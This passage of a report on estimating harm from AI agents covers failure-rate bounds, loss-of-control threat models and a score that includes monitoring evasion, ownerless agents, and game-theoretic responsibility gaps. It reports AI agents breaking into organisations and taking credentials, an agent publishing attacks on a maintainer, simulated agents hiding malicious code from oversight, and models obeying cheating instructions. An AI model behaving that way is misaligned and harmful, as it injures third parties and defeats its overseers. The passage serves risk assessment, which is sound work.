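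If an agent runs 10,000 times a day, an upper bound of 1 per cent on its failure rate still allows 100 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer needs 30,000 tests without a failure. Lowering it to one a year takes about 11 million.

The same rule applies to the last row of the table, where five models had no incidents in 44 runs between them. Even if the models were equally safe and the runs were independent, the upper bound on their incident rate would be about 7 per cent. That is close to the 8 per cent AISI saw overall, so the lack of incidents is only weak evidence that these five were safer.

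Larger tests find failures that 300 runs would probably miss. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software-security company Socket, reports 34 serious flags for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of 54,218 tasks. If the flags were spread evenly, someone who ran only 300 of the tasks with Astra would have had about an 83 per cent chance of seeing none. At 10,000 tasks a day, the same rate would produce about six flags a day. Although Astra had fewer flags overall, it searched for login credentials more often than Sol did. Socket's figures are second-hand and come from a simulation, so they deserve less weight than AISI's or Anthropic's own counts.

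The rule of three also assumes that the tests resemble the work the agent will do. If the developer's 300 invoices all came from honest suppliers, the clean record provides no evidence of how the agent would handle forged ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Severity, reversibility and uncertainty

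Bengio and colleagues list three features of an agent's surroundings that affect how much damage it can do: how critical the systems it works with are, what it can reach, and what it may do. Option A serves small firms, so its systems are less critical than a power grid. But it can reach every client's machines and may empty their accounts, so the assessor should record both a typical loss of perhaps $10,000 and a worst case of everything in the account.

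Some harms can be reversed, though often only for a short time. The operator can refile a misfiled receipt at any time, but may be able to recall a payment only before the bank completes it. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, a model obtained login credentials and several hundred rows of a company's data. The company can replace the credentials but can't make the data secret again.

Reversing a harm also depends on somebody noticing it. Anthropic found its incidents only in late July, although the earliest dates from April. The two organisations it had managed to reach by then had noticed nothing. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of a security alert, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun three days earlier. An assessor who asks only how quickly an operator can switch an agent off will therefore underestimate the damage. These delays also mean the number of known incidents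 is a minimum.

The assessor's last step is to state the uncertainty, which grows with each probability she multiplies. If each of three probabilities could be three times too high or too low, their product could be up to 27 times too high or too low. All three are unlikely to be wrong by that much in the same direction, but a single figure such as "2 per cent" would still be misleading. She should give a range and say which input matters most. For the payment agent, this is probably the chance that the automatic check misses an invoice that has already fooled the agent. The operator can measure this directly by running the check on a collection of such invoices.

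### Loss of control

Loss of control is the most severe outcome on the scale, because regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on systems that actively undermine control, and treat people's gradual over-reliance on AI as a different problem. The July incidents were not losses of control in this sense, because AISI stopped its agents once it noticed them, and the Hugging Face attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended.

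According to Bengio and colleagues, AI systems could cause a loss of control only if they had the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity. The capabilities include evading oversight, carrying out long plans and resisting shutdown. The propensity could come from a person who instructs a system to escape control, or from training that gives the system goals its developers did not intend.

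Experts disagree about how likely inadequately controlled agents are to cause harm. Some think that outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. Others expect that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. These disagreements are mostly about how capable future systems will be, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Records of past incidents can inform forecasts but can't settle the disagreements, because those systems do not exist yet.

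In an assessment published in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that agents could not yet operate autonomously for as long as a loss of control would require. The Hugging Face attack is evidence against part of that judgement, since hundreds of agents worked together for days. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls it "a major warning shot". The attack does not show that agents could keep running despite determined efforts to shut them down, which is the most important part of the definition of loss of control.

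### A score built from three factors

Researchers cannot measure how often AI systems escape control by letting it happen. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, try to predict it from cheaper tests. They borrow an idea from criminology, that harmful conduct requires motivation, ability and weak control at the same time. Their score is a product of three factors, each between 0 and 1:

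LoC = M × C × E

M, misaligned motive, is the average result for five tendencies, including self-preservation, power-seeking and sycophancy (seeking a user's approval at the expense of truth or safety). C, harm-enabling capability, covers autonomous operation, hacking, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. E, monitoring evasion, covers abilities such as deception and sabotage. In total, 29 tasks measure 13 such tendencies and capabilities. The factors are multiplied, so a model that scores zero on any of them scores zero overall.

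To check the score, Huang and colleagues tested 13 models in 20 simulated scenarios, with 20 cases per scenario. They counted a failure only when a model completed the harmful objective and a monitoring model did not catch it. The models scored between 0.06 and 0.17, and the correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84. With only 13 models, the 95 per cent interval around that correlation is wide, from roughly 0.54 to 0.95. For individual pairs of a model and a scenario, the correlation fell to 0.57. The score therefore seems more useful for deciding which models need closer examination than for predicting what one model will do in one situation.

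The score is not a probability of failure, since Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32 per cent of the cases and no model scored above 0.17. The 32 per cent also does not estimate how often the model would fail in deployment, because the bad motive is built into some scenarios. In one, the instructions tell a security agent to keep a hidden copy of malicious code that it is supposed to delete. If a model passed all 400 cases, the rule of three would put its failure rate below 0.75 per cent. But the 20 cases within each scenario differ only in surface details, and counting each scenario only once raises that bound to about 14 per cent.

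Huang and colleagues also used the results to choose countermeasures for Qwen3.5-27B. Extra training against its worst tendencies cut the failure rate from 32 to 25 per cent. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect cut it from 32 to 30 per cent, and the two measures together cut it to 22 per cent. If the measures worked independently, the combined rate would be about 23 per cent, so assuming independence caused little error in this experiment.

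Huang and colleagues' framework leaves out the setting in which people deploy a system, which is important for the choice between payment agents. Bengio and colleagues include that setting as their third condition, but Huang and colleagues' third factor is a property of the model. The same model would therefore get the same score in Option A, where it can empty an account, and in Option B, where it can't.

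The framework also requires a misaligned motive, but control can fail without one. Anthropic saw no evidence that its models pursued goals of their own when they broke into three organisations. The models were carrying out an assigned task, mostly in the false belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. An estimate that required a misaligned motive would leave out these break-ins. A fault tree for an agent therefore needs an OR gate near the top, with one branch for deliberate evasion and another for mistakes about the task or its limits.

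### Rare catastrophes

Estimates based on past losses become unreliable when most of the expected harm comes from events too rare to appear in the records. Suppose that failures of a class of agents cost $1 million in 999 years out of 1,000 and $10 billion in the remaining year. The average is about $11 million a year. An assessor with 100 years of perfect records would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding no catastrophic year, and would then estimate the average at $1 million. Records for agents go back only a few years, and agents have changed a great deal in that time.

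Even 30,000 clean test runs leave an upper bound of one failure in 10,000, so an assessor can't use them to tell whether the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million or one in a billion. If the catastrophe would cost $10 billion, the expected loss is $10,000 per run in the first case and $10 in the second. Her estimate therefore depends almost entirely on a probability she has not observed, and averaging it with well-measured losses from misdirected payments makes little sense. It is better to report the two separately. How to choose a rule for acting on them is a question for decision theory.

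Near misses can help assessors estimate harm because they show how many of the steps toward a catastrophe an agent has already taken. AISI describes the margin between failure and success as narrow in several of its cases, because it depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier. Sometimes the assessor can be more confident about severity than about probability. If the bank caps an agent's transfers at $500 per client account per night, the loss is limited even if her estimate of the agent's failure rate is badly wrong. With 500 clients, a shared fault could still cost up to $250,000 in one night.

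## How is the harm from an accountability gap estimated?

To estimate the harm from an accountability gap, an assessor starts with the failures already estimated and works out how much more frequent and severe they are when no one is accountable for the agent's actions. This estimate leaves aside the philosophical dispute about blame. It is needed in addition to an estimate of control because, for example, a cap on an agent's transfers limits how much a client can lose in one night but doesn't affect how much of that money she gets back.

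### Four losses

Suppose a payment agent sends $500 of a bakery's money to the wrong supplier, and the agent has no operator. The bakery's uncompensated loss is $500 less whatever it recovers from its bank or its own insurer. Uncompensated loss is the easiest part of the harm to express in money.

An operator who never expects to be held accountable for a failure also has less reason to prevent one, so more failures occur. The assessor can estimate the harm from these extra failures as she would for any others, if she can estimate how many there are. This is difficult because she can see how often an agent fails under its actual operator, but not how often it would have failed under one who faced greater consequences for failure.

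If nobody investigates a failure and fixes the fault, the agent is likely to fail in the same way again. Suppose Option B, the payment agent with narrow permissions and no operator, has 500 clients who each have a 2 per cent chance a year of losing $500. The agent will fail about ten times a year, costing the clients about $5,000. If five of those failures come from a single fault, an operator who fixed it after the first would save the clients $2,000 that year, or $4 each, and $2,500 in every later year.

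The victim may also want an explanation, an apology or the correction of a false record. Courts award money for damaged reputations, but explanations have no market price. The assessor can instead count the people who suffer a serious harm and cannot get an explanation, and report that number alongside the monetary estimate.

Lost care and lost repair change how often the agent fails. Lost compensation and lost explanations change what a failure does to the victim.

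### How agents lose their owners

A victim's chance of finding someone to hold accountable depends partly on how the agent was launched. In the Harvard Gazette, Weinstock explains that the law normally traces an agent's actions back to the person it acts for, even if that person's agent has created another agent. He and his colleagues envisage thousands of layers of agents reporting to each other, with no way to connect cause and effect. Even much shorter chains could be hard to follow. If each hand-off between agents leaves a usable record 95 per cent of the time, an investigator can follow a chain of ten hand-offs about 60 per cent of the time, but a chain of 50 only about 8 per cent. A platform that logged every hand-off in one place would greatly improve these odds.

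It can be hard to trace who used an open model, which anyone can download and alter. Tracing schemes often rely on the company that hosts a model to log who used it, but a model on someone's own computer has no such company. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* adds that programmers all over the world may have contributed to an agent's code, which makes it hard to trace liability to any one of them.

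Other agents lose their owner after they start running. Weinstock compares a forgotten agent that is still running to a stray dog. Hu and Fangting write that an agent on a blockchain could lose its owner if the owner dies, loses the cryptographic key that controls the agent, or belongs to an online organisation whose members have stopped taking part. The agent keeps paying its own bills, and nothing on the blockchain records that its owner has gone. If it runs out of money it freezes, but anyone can revive it by topping up its wallet, even decades later. An assessor therefore can't assume that the risk from such an agent ends when its money runs out.

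An agent that runs on a blockchain may be very hard to stop. In 2016 the users of Ethereum, a large blockchain, had to make a disputed change to the whole network to halt a single program. Some agents also run inside sealed hardware that hides their keys even from the people who deployed them. A court could still order a known deployer to pay for the harm such an agent causes, but the deployer could not inspect the agent to explain or repair the fault.

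Owners can also hide behind shell companies. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* points out that shipowners have long done this, and that maritime courts respond by seizing the ship and selling it to pay the victims. A court might similarly seize an agent's operating funds. If an agent lost a client $500 and the court found $300 in its wallet, the client would recover 60 per cent of the loss. This would not work if the wallet's keys were sealed in hardware that the court could not open.

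### Was the agent that attacked a maintainer ownerless?

The agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh had an owner, as Shambaugh's accounts show, but the public never learned the owner's identity. Weinstock mistakenly describes the agent as having no owner.

The dispute began over a small performance improvement that the agent, MJ Rathbun, offered for an issue marked as suitable for a first contribution (Willison, 2026). In an early post on his blog, Shambaugh called the agent untraceable and asked everyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether it was theirs. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. In a later post, Shambaugh mentions clues to the operator's location, which he withheld to avoid a witch hunt.

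MJ Rathbun therefore had an owner, though an unidentified one. Shambaugh could ask the operator to shut it down, and its account on GitHub, the site where it had offered its code, then became inactive. If the agent had been ownerless, there would have been nobody to ask. Still, the operator had kept it running for six days after the attack.

Shambaugh suffered most of the four losses to some degree. Without a name he had nobody to sue, and his loss would have been hard to value in money anyway. He spent hours on the day of the attack writing a reply, and the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* says that he told his story at "tremendous cost to his privacy".

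The operator took little care. When the agent reported comments on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew complaints, the operator told it to "act more professional". This fits the idea that anonymous people take less care, but it does not show that anonymity was the cause. Summer Yue had good reason to be careful with her own inbox, and she still lost her emails to an OpenClaw agent.

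Shambaugh, the victim, was left to do most of the investigation. Using a volunteer's method, Shambaugh built a timeline from public data and found that the agent had published the attack eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity. The operator shared a file of instructions that defined the agent's personality and included the line "Don't stand down", but could not say when that line had appeared or whether the agent had added it. A copy of the file that the agent posted lacks the last several lines. The operator's statement also includes the words "I did tell it what to say", presumably with a "not" missing. Outsiders cannot check the operator's account without the agent's private logs.

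Shambaugh got a partial explanation, that the agent was a "social experiment", but he never learned why the operator left it running after the attack. He considered the apology half-hearted.

He was also the victim of a second AI failure, which ended differently. When the news site Ars Technica covered the story, its senior AI reporter published quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented. The site admitted the error, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh still wanted a clearer retraction notice, but he knew whom to ask for it, and he regards the response as accountability working as it should.

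### Do people behave worse when a machine acts for them?

Experiments can come close to testing whether operators take less care when they act through an agent, which a single case can't show. In the main experiments in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people rolled a die ten times and earned one cent for each point they reported. An honest participant would earn about 35 cents on average, and one who always reported a six would earn 60.

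The first experiment assigned 597 people at random to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways.

| How participants reported | What they had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | Report each roll | About 95% |
| By rules | Tell the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| By examples | Choose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine | About 50% |
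| By a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, with 801 people, let those in the three machine groups choose to report the rolls themselves. About half chose the machine, and they were honest at almost the same rates as in the first experiment. Köbis and colleagues think that people cheat more when they can get a machine to lie without spelling out the lie. This explanation does not account well for the fall in honesty among people who wrote explicit rules, a result the researchers had not expected.

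Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a participant who set it at random would have counted as honest about 14 per cent of the time, close to the 15 per cent observed. Some people may therefore have been indifferent or curious about the dial rather than keen to cheat. The main findings held when Köbis and colleagues compared the size of the reported numbers instead, but random settings would raise those numbers too.

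The experiment did not vary accountability, which matters more to an assessor. Participants in every group earned whatever was reported, so the differences between groups come from how openly participants had to ask for a lie. An operator who tells an agent to "increase sales" is in a similar position to a participant turning the dial, whether or not anyone can trace her. The results are therefore better evidence about vague instructions than about anonymity.

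Köbis and colleagues also compared machines with human helpers. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear sign that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. In a similar game about declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, people asked machines to cheat slightly more, intending them to declare 82.9 per cent of the income, compared with 85 per cent for humans.

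The human and machine helpers differed much more. Köbis and colleagues found that across the two games, humans obeyed only roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money, while machines obeyed about 60 to 95 per cent. A firm that replaces an employee with an agent may therefore lose the safeguard of someone who might refuse. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old, so the rates may not hold for current ones. Adding an explicit ban on the particular kind of cheating to the user's instructions reduced obedience the most.

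The evidence is mixed. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) found that people who delegated to artificial agents behaved more cooperatively in a game where a group has to contribute enough money to avoid a likely loss. It also cites a study by Hamman and colleagues in which people who could choose a human to share out money for them tended to choose whoever would give away the least. Delegating can therefore make people less generous even when the delegate is human.

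### A natural experiment in Texas

The oil industry offers more direct evidence of what happens when operators have to pay. A firm is "judgment-proof" if it could cause more damage than it can pay for. If a driller with $50,000 pollutes a town's groundwater and the clean-up costs $1 million, the driller can lose only the $50,000, because bankruptcy lets it escape the rest.

In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond what their own assets would cover. Insurers set premiums according to a driller's finances and safety record, so careless firms with little money paid the most. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this change to measure the effect of bankruptcy protection. Large firms could already pay for most of the damage they might do, so they are the comparison group. If something else had made the whole industry safer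 in 2001, their records should have improved too.

The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) compares violations of water-protection rules in the two years before the law and the two years after. Small drillers committed noticeably fewer violations after it, while large drillers showed no meaningful change. The summary does not give a percentage for the decline, but Boomhower calls the environmental improvement among small firms substantial. Small firms also produced less, and those with the worst environmental records left the industry. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

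This study is good evidence that financial responsibility can reduce harm, but it is hard to apply to AI agents. The drillers were known firms and a well can't move, so the study concerns operators who could not pay rather than operators nobody could find. It is more relevant to a version of Option A whose operator has no money or insurance than to an agent like MJ Rathbun.

Part of the improvement also came from firms leaving the industry. An operator who cannot afford to insure a risky agent might leave the market too, or might keep running the agent anonymously on a home computer. In the second case, the insured operators' record would improve while the total harm stayed the same or grew. Insurers would also have less information, because an agent's safety record is short and may go out of date when its developer changes the model.

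The law did not remove the problem even in Texas. Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* reports more than 12,000 abandoned wells with no known or solvent owner in April 2026, 37 per cent more than a year earlier. It quotes a campaigner who blames the sale of ageing wells to ever smaller companies. Cowan (2026), in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars*, puts the clean-up bill at $202 million, with taxpayers bearing a growing share. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, study how wells move between firms when some owners can avoid the environmental costs. A company could similarly sell an ageing agent to a firm with no assets, so an assessor should ask who owns the agent now and who is likely to own it in a few years.

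### From four losses to an estimate

To turn the uncompensated loss into a number, the assessor multiplies the probability of a failure (p) by the size of the loss (L) and by the share of it that the victim does not recover (u):

Expected unrecovered loss = p × L × u

The earlier comparison of payment agents assumed that Option A's insured operator refunds every loss. Suppose instead, again with invented figures, that 80 per cent of claims succeed and that a successful client recovers 90 per cent of her money after paying her lawyer. She then recovers 72 per cent on average, so the unrecovered share, u, is 0.28. With a 2 per cent chance of losing $10,000, her expected unrecovered loss under Option A is 0.02 × $10,000 × 0.28, or $56 a year. Under Option B she recovers nothing, but a failure costs only $500, so her expected unrecovered loss is $10 a year. If fees and usefulness are equal, she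 is better off with Option B. Her expected unrecovered loss is lower under Option A only if she recovers more than 95 per cent of her losses on average.

To isolate the effect of the gap, the assessor has to keep the agent the same and change only the operator. For example, an anonymous operator might run Option A's agent with the same wide permissions, but take less care and never pay refunds.

| | Known, insured operator | Anonymous operator |
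|---|---|---|
| Chance of a $10,000 failure in a year | 2% | 3% |
| Expected loss before refunds | $200 | $300 |
| Share the client does not recover | 28% | 100% |
| Expected unrecovered loss | $56 | $300 |

The accountability gap costs the client $244 a year. She loses $144 in refunds that she would have received at the original failure rate, and the extra failures cost her another $100.

The 3 per cent is the least well-supported number in the table. The Texas study and most of the experiments suggest that it should be higher than 2 per cent, but they do not show how much higher for an AI agent. If anonymity did not affect care, the client's unrecovered loss would be $200. If it tripled the failure rate, the loss would be $600. The $144 in lost refunds is the same in both cases, and an assessor can estimate it from contracts, insurance policies and court records without data on deterrence.

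She also has to avoid counting lost deterrence twice. If her failure rate comes from agents with anonymous operators, it already includes the effect of the operators' carelessness, so she shouldn't add another $100 for lost deterrence. If it comes from agents with insured operators, she has to raise it before applying it to an agent whose operator is anonymous. A rate from a developer's laboratory tests reflects how the model behaves but not how carefully an operator supervises it, so she has to adjust it whether the operator is anonymous or insured.

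Lost repair can also be counted twice. In the example of Option B's 500 clients, the ten failures a year already included the repeats that an operator would have prevented. The $4 per client for those repeats is therefore part of the $10 expected loss and should not be added to it.

A regulator interested in the total harm should use the losses before refunds. By that measure the gap costs $100 per client, less whatever the known operator spends on the extra care. Refunds still matter if those who bear the losses cannot afford them. A bakery that loses $10,000 may have to close, whereas an insurer with thousands of customers can easily absorb the same loss.

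These sums leave out the value of an explanation, but the assessor can calculate how large it would have to be to change the decision. Option A leaves the client $46 a year worse off than Option B, but A's operator can explain a failure, while nobody can explain one under B. With a 2 per cent chance of failure, the client would have to value each explanation at $46 ÷ 0.02, or $2,300, to prefer A. Few people would pay that to understand a misdirected payment, though many might pay it to learn why an agent had published false accusations against them. Any value the explanation has in preventing the next failure should already be counted in the failure rate, so the $2,300 has to reflect only what knowing the reason is worth to the client.

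## Can someone always be held responsible when many agents decide?

The comparisons of payment agents so far have assumed that an agent has one operator or none. But most agents depend on several parties, each of which may be able to blame another when something goes wrong. Logicians and game theorists have studied whether decision rules can ensure that somebody is responsible for every bad result. They use narrow technical definitions of "responsible" that differ from one theorist to another, and the answer depends heavily on the definition.

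### Who could have prevented the harm?

A game form describes a decision by listing the players, the actions open to each player and the outcome of every combination of actions. Unlike a game, it leaves out the players' preferences, which aren't needed here because whether a player could have prevented a harm doesn't depend on whether it wanted to. A player can be a person, a company or an AI system.

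Pavel Naumov of the University of Southampton and several co-authors base responsibility on what a player could have guaranteed. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, hold a player responsible for a harm if it happened and the player had an action that would have prevented it whatever the other players did. This is a strict version of the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the principle its usual wording in 1969 in order to argue against it.

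The test can hold someone responsible whom few people would blame. Naumov's uncle broke his neck when he braked at a yellow light and a lorry hit his car from behind. Jiang and Naumov assume that the lorry was too heavy to stop in time, so its driver could not have prevented the collision, but the uncle could have prevented it by driving on. Under the test, the uncle alone is responsible, although he was trying to obey the law.

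### A developer and a deployer

Suppose a criminal sends a forged invoice to a payment agent. The developer can build in a filter that rejects forgeries, and the deployer can limit the agent to approved suppliers. Assume for now that either measure is certain to stop the payment.

| | Deployer allows only approved suppliers | Deployer allows any supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Developer adds a filter | No loss | No loss |
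| Developer adds no filter | No loss | Loss. Both are responsible. |

If neither acts, both are responsible, because each could have prevented the loss alone. Naumov and his co-authors call this diffusion of responsibility. Jiang and Naumov treat it as a fault because each party can blame the other, and because people who share a duty may each leave it to somebody else. It may still help the client, who has two parties to pursue.

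Now suppose the agent has a security flaw. The developer has to release a patch, and the deployer has to switch on automatic updates so that the agent installs it. The agent is safe only if both do their part, and neither knows what the other has chosen.

| | Deployer switches updates on | Deployer leaves updates off |
|---|---|---|
| Developer releases a patch | No break-in | Break-in. Nobody is responsible. |
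| Developer releases no patch | Break-in. Nobody is responsible. | Break-in. Nobody is responsible. |

Neither the developer nor the deployer could have guaranteed safety alone. A patch would not have helped if the deployer had left updates off, and switching updates on would not have helped if the developer had released no patch. So if neither acts, neither is responsible. Game theorists call a harm for which no single player is responsible a responsibility gap, and some call it a responsibility void. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, distinguish it from the gap that Matthias and other philosophers discuss, which arises because a machine is not a moral agent. Both players in the patch example are ordinary companies, and the gap comes entirely from how their choices combine.

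### Changing the order of moves

Suppose instead that the developer chooses first and the deployer can see whether there is a patch. If there is one and the deployer leaves updates off, the deployer is responsible, because switching them on would have guaranteed safety. If there is no patch, nobody is responsible, as before. The gap has shrunk from three cells of the table to two. Jiang and Naumov (2025) reach the same result in *Higher-Order Responsibility* for two factories that each hold enough pollutant to kill the fish in a river. They compare the method to "give way" signs, which set the order in which drivers decide and so make a particular driver responsible for a collision.

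Having agents decide in the right order can sometimes remove a responsibility gap completely. In another of Jiang and Naumov's examples, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a salsa competition that requires each team to present a woman and a man in the same colour. Each has a red, a white and a blue costume. They forget to coordinate, arrive in three different colours and are out of the competition. Nobody could have guaranteed a match, so nobody is responsible. If Ann had chosen first, then Bob, then Charles, either man could have matched her, and both would be responsible. If the men had chosen first and Ann last, she could have matched one of them, and she alone would be responsible.

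No order of decisions removes the gap in their clemency example. In many US states, a prisoner on death row escapes execution only if the state's clemency board and the governor both support the petition. The board decides first. If it refuses, the governor can't overrule it. But the board could not have guaranteed the prisoner's survival, because the governor might have refused later. If the prisoner was innocent, neither is responsible for the execution under the test. Having the governor decide first only swaps their positions. The patch example has the same structure, so its gap also remains in either order.

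Having players move in turn does not remove diffusion of responsibility either, because a player who could guarantee preventing the outcome without knowing the others' choices can still do so after learning some of them.

For the gaps that remain, Jiang and Naumov propose a weaker kind of responsibility. If the developer had released a patch, any break-in would have been the deployer's responsibility. By not releasing one, the developer allowed a harm for which nobody would be responsible, which makes it "second-order" responsible. They compare this to a conference paper that nobody reviews. The reviewer is responsible if the chair assigned one, and otherwise the chair is second-order responsible.

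They prove that when n players each act once in a fixed sequence, somebody is always responsible at some order up to n if the harm was avoidable. In the patch example, this agrees better with common sense than the original test, which excuses a developer that never wrote a patch. However, responsibility becomes more indirect in longer chains. If ten firms must all act to prevent a harm and the first one doesn't, it is responsible only at the tenth order, and a court would probably want a simpler reason for making it pay. The main alternative is to hold the smallest group that could have prevented the harm jointly responsible, but its members can then blame one another again.

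### Every solution gives somebody the last word

Several theorems limit how far a designer can avoid both gaps and diffusion by choosing the rules carefully. They all involve what theorists call a dictator, a player who can bring about any of the possible outcomes, whatever the others do.

Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, use a different test from Naumov's. They hold a person responsible for a feature of an outcome if her action helped to cause it and she had another action that was less likely to do so, even if she could not have prevented it. In their example, a hiring committee chooses between two social choice theorists, Ben and Alice, and an econometrician, Charlie. The vote is a three-way tie, which the chair breaks in favour of Ben. A member who voted for Alice is responsible for the hiring of a social choice theorist, because a vote for Charlie would have been less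 likely to contribute to it. She is not responsible for the hiring of a man. A member who voted for Charlie is responsible for that, but not for the hiring of a social choice theorist.

Braham and van Hees call this fragmentation, because different people are responsible for different features of one outcome. They prove that if there are at least three possible outcomes, any procedure that never produces a void or fragmentation has a dictator. Parties that share a decision therefore have to accept the possibility of one or the other. Braham and van Hees prefer fragmentation, since voids would let managers escape responsibility for corporate disasters such as the Bhopal gas leak. If responsibility for an agent's failure is fragmented, the victim can at least approach somebody about each part of it, though the parties may dispute how much each owes. The theorem shows only that some combination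 of actions produces a void or fragmentation, and that combination may be unlikely.

Naumov and Tao return to the guarantee test and apply it to yes-or-no decisions. They require somebody to be responsible whichever outcome occurs, including a good one. In one example, a dean can decide a question herself or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. No committee member can guarantee either outcome, so none is ever responsible, but the dean always is because she could have decided the other way. Under this test, a company that lets three AI agents vote on a payment is also responsible if it could have made the decision itself.

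The dean's procedure is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that however events unfold, they reach a point at which one player can guarantee either outcome. Which player that is may depend on how events unfold. Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure has no gap if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. Part of the reason is that one player can't have the power to force a yes while another has the power to force a no. So if someone must be able to prevent a yes and someone must be able to prevent a no, the same player ends up with both powers.

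The result holds only for decisions with two outcomes in which every player knows what has already happened. With a third outcome, a player may be able to block any particular outcome without being able to force one, so the procedure can avoid gaps without a dictator. When players have incomplete information, Naumov and Tao hold a player responsible only if the player knew which action would have prevented the outcome. If Bob draws one of two straws from Alice's closed hand, one choice would win, but he can't tell which. Similarly, an employee might have been able to reject a forged invoice but not to distinguish it from a genuine one. Under this stricter test, every procedure without a gap still meets a looser definition of an elected dictatorship, but some procedures that meet that definition have gaps.

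In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) prove that when players take turns and can see all earlier moves, any procedure without diffusion is an elected dictatorship. If there are only two players, such a procedure makes one of them a dictator from the start. The two-player case resembles a race to become the one who decides, which one player can always make sure of winning. So if a developer and a deployer act in turn and want to rule out diffusion for every outcome, one of them must be able to decide alone.

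An elected dictatorship can still have diffusion. The US Congress can pass a bill over the President's veto, so if Congress counts as one player, it is a dictator. But when the President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override, both could have made the bill law, and both are responsible for its failure. A majority vote by secret ballot has neither diffusion nor a dictator. The theorem on diffusion does not cover it, because the voters act at the same time. It does have responsibility gaps, since no single voter can guarantee the result.

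Jiang and Naumov set a weaker requirement, since they count responsibility only for harm. In their model, each player acts once in a fixed order. They find many non-trivial procedures that avoid both gaps and diffusion, including the salsa competition with Ann choosing last. But their lemmas imply that whenever harm is possible in such a procedure, one player's choice still settles whether it happens. For example, a payment service could send small invoices to the deployer's staff and large ones to the client for a final decision. Exactly one party would be responsible for each bad payment, and only that party could have stopped it.

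### Checking a larger system

When there are only a few parties, an assessor can find responsibility gaps and diffusion by listing every combination of actions in a table. Five parties with two actions each have 32 combinations, but thirty have more than a billion. For that many, she would have to describe the rules with a logical formula, which can be much shorter than the table.

Jiang and Naumov show that working from such a formula is hard. To rule out gaps, the assessor must confirm that for every harmful combination of actions, there is a player with an alternative that prevents the harm for every choice by later players. This alternation of "for every", "there is" and "for every" puts the problem in a class called Π₃, and they prove that it is as hard as any problem in that class. Ruling out diffusion is a problem in Π₂, which has one fewer alternation. Unexpectedly, ruling out gaps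 and diffusion together is also in Π₂. Nobody knows an efficient general method for either class, and most computer scientists think none exists.

Checking for second-order and higher gaps is harder still. Jiang and Naumov place the problem for order d in the class with 2d + 1 alternating layers, which means five layers for second-order gaps. These results describe the worst case, and a particular system may be easy to check. They still give a designer a reason to limit how many parties can affect a dangerous action, rather than connect dozens of parties and look for gaps afterwards.

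### Two checkers or one?

Giving one party the final decision makes responsibility clear, but it can weaken control. Suppose two people independently check an agent's payments, either can block a payment, and each misses 10 per cent of the harmful ones. Together they miss 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1), so 10 of every 1,000 harmful payments get through, compared with 100 if only one person checks.

Under the guarantee test, the two checkers create diffusion, because either could have blocked each payment that got through. If sharing responsibility makes them careless, part of the benefit is lost. If each misses a fraction m, together they miss m², which exceeds 10 per cent when m is above √0.1, about 32 per cent.

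| Each checker misses | The pair misses | Harmful payments that get through, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10 |
| 20% | 4% | 40 |
| 32% | about 10% | about 100 |
| 40% | 16% | 160 |

The pair therefore remains better than one careful checker even if both become three times as careless. The margin is smaller if they tend to miss the same payments. If the second checker misses half of the payments the first one misses, the pair does worse than the one careful checker once the first checker's miss rate exceeds 20 per cent.

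It is not known whether shared responsibility makes checkers this careless. Naumov and his co-authors mention the bystander effect, in which people who see something go wrong leave it to others to intervene, but do not measure it. An operator can measure the combined effect by slipping known forgeries into the payments and counting how many get past both checkers.

Clients also care about refunds. Suppose that each checker in a pair misses 20 per cent of errors, and that clients recover nothing because the two blame each other. If every missed error loses clients the same amount, they would be better off with one careful checker only if they then recovered more than 60 per cent of their money. If the pair stayed careful, they would need to recover more than 90 per cent. Making one person clearly responsible is therefore a poor reason to remove a second check, unless that check has become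 very careless or refunds are very reliable.

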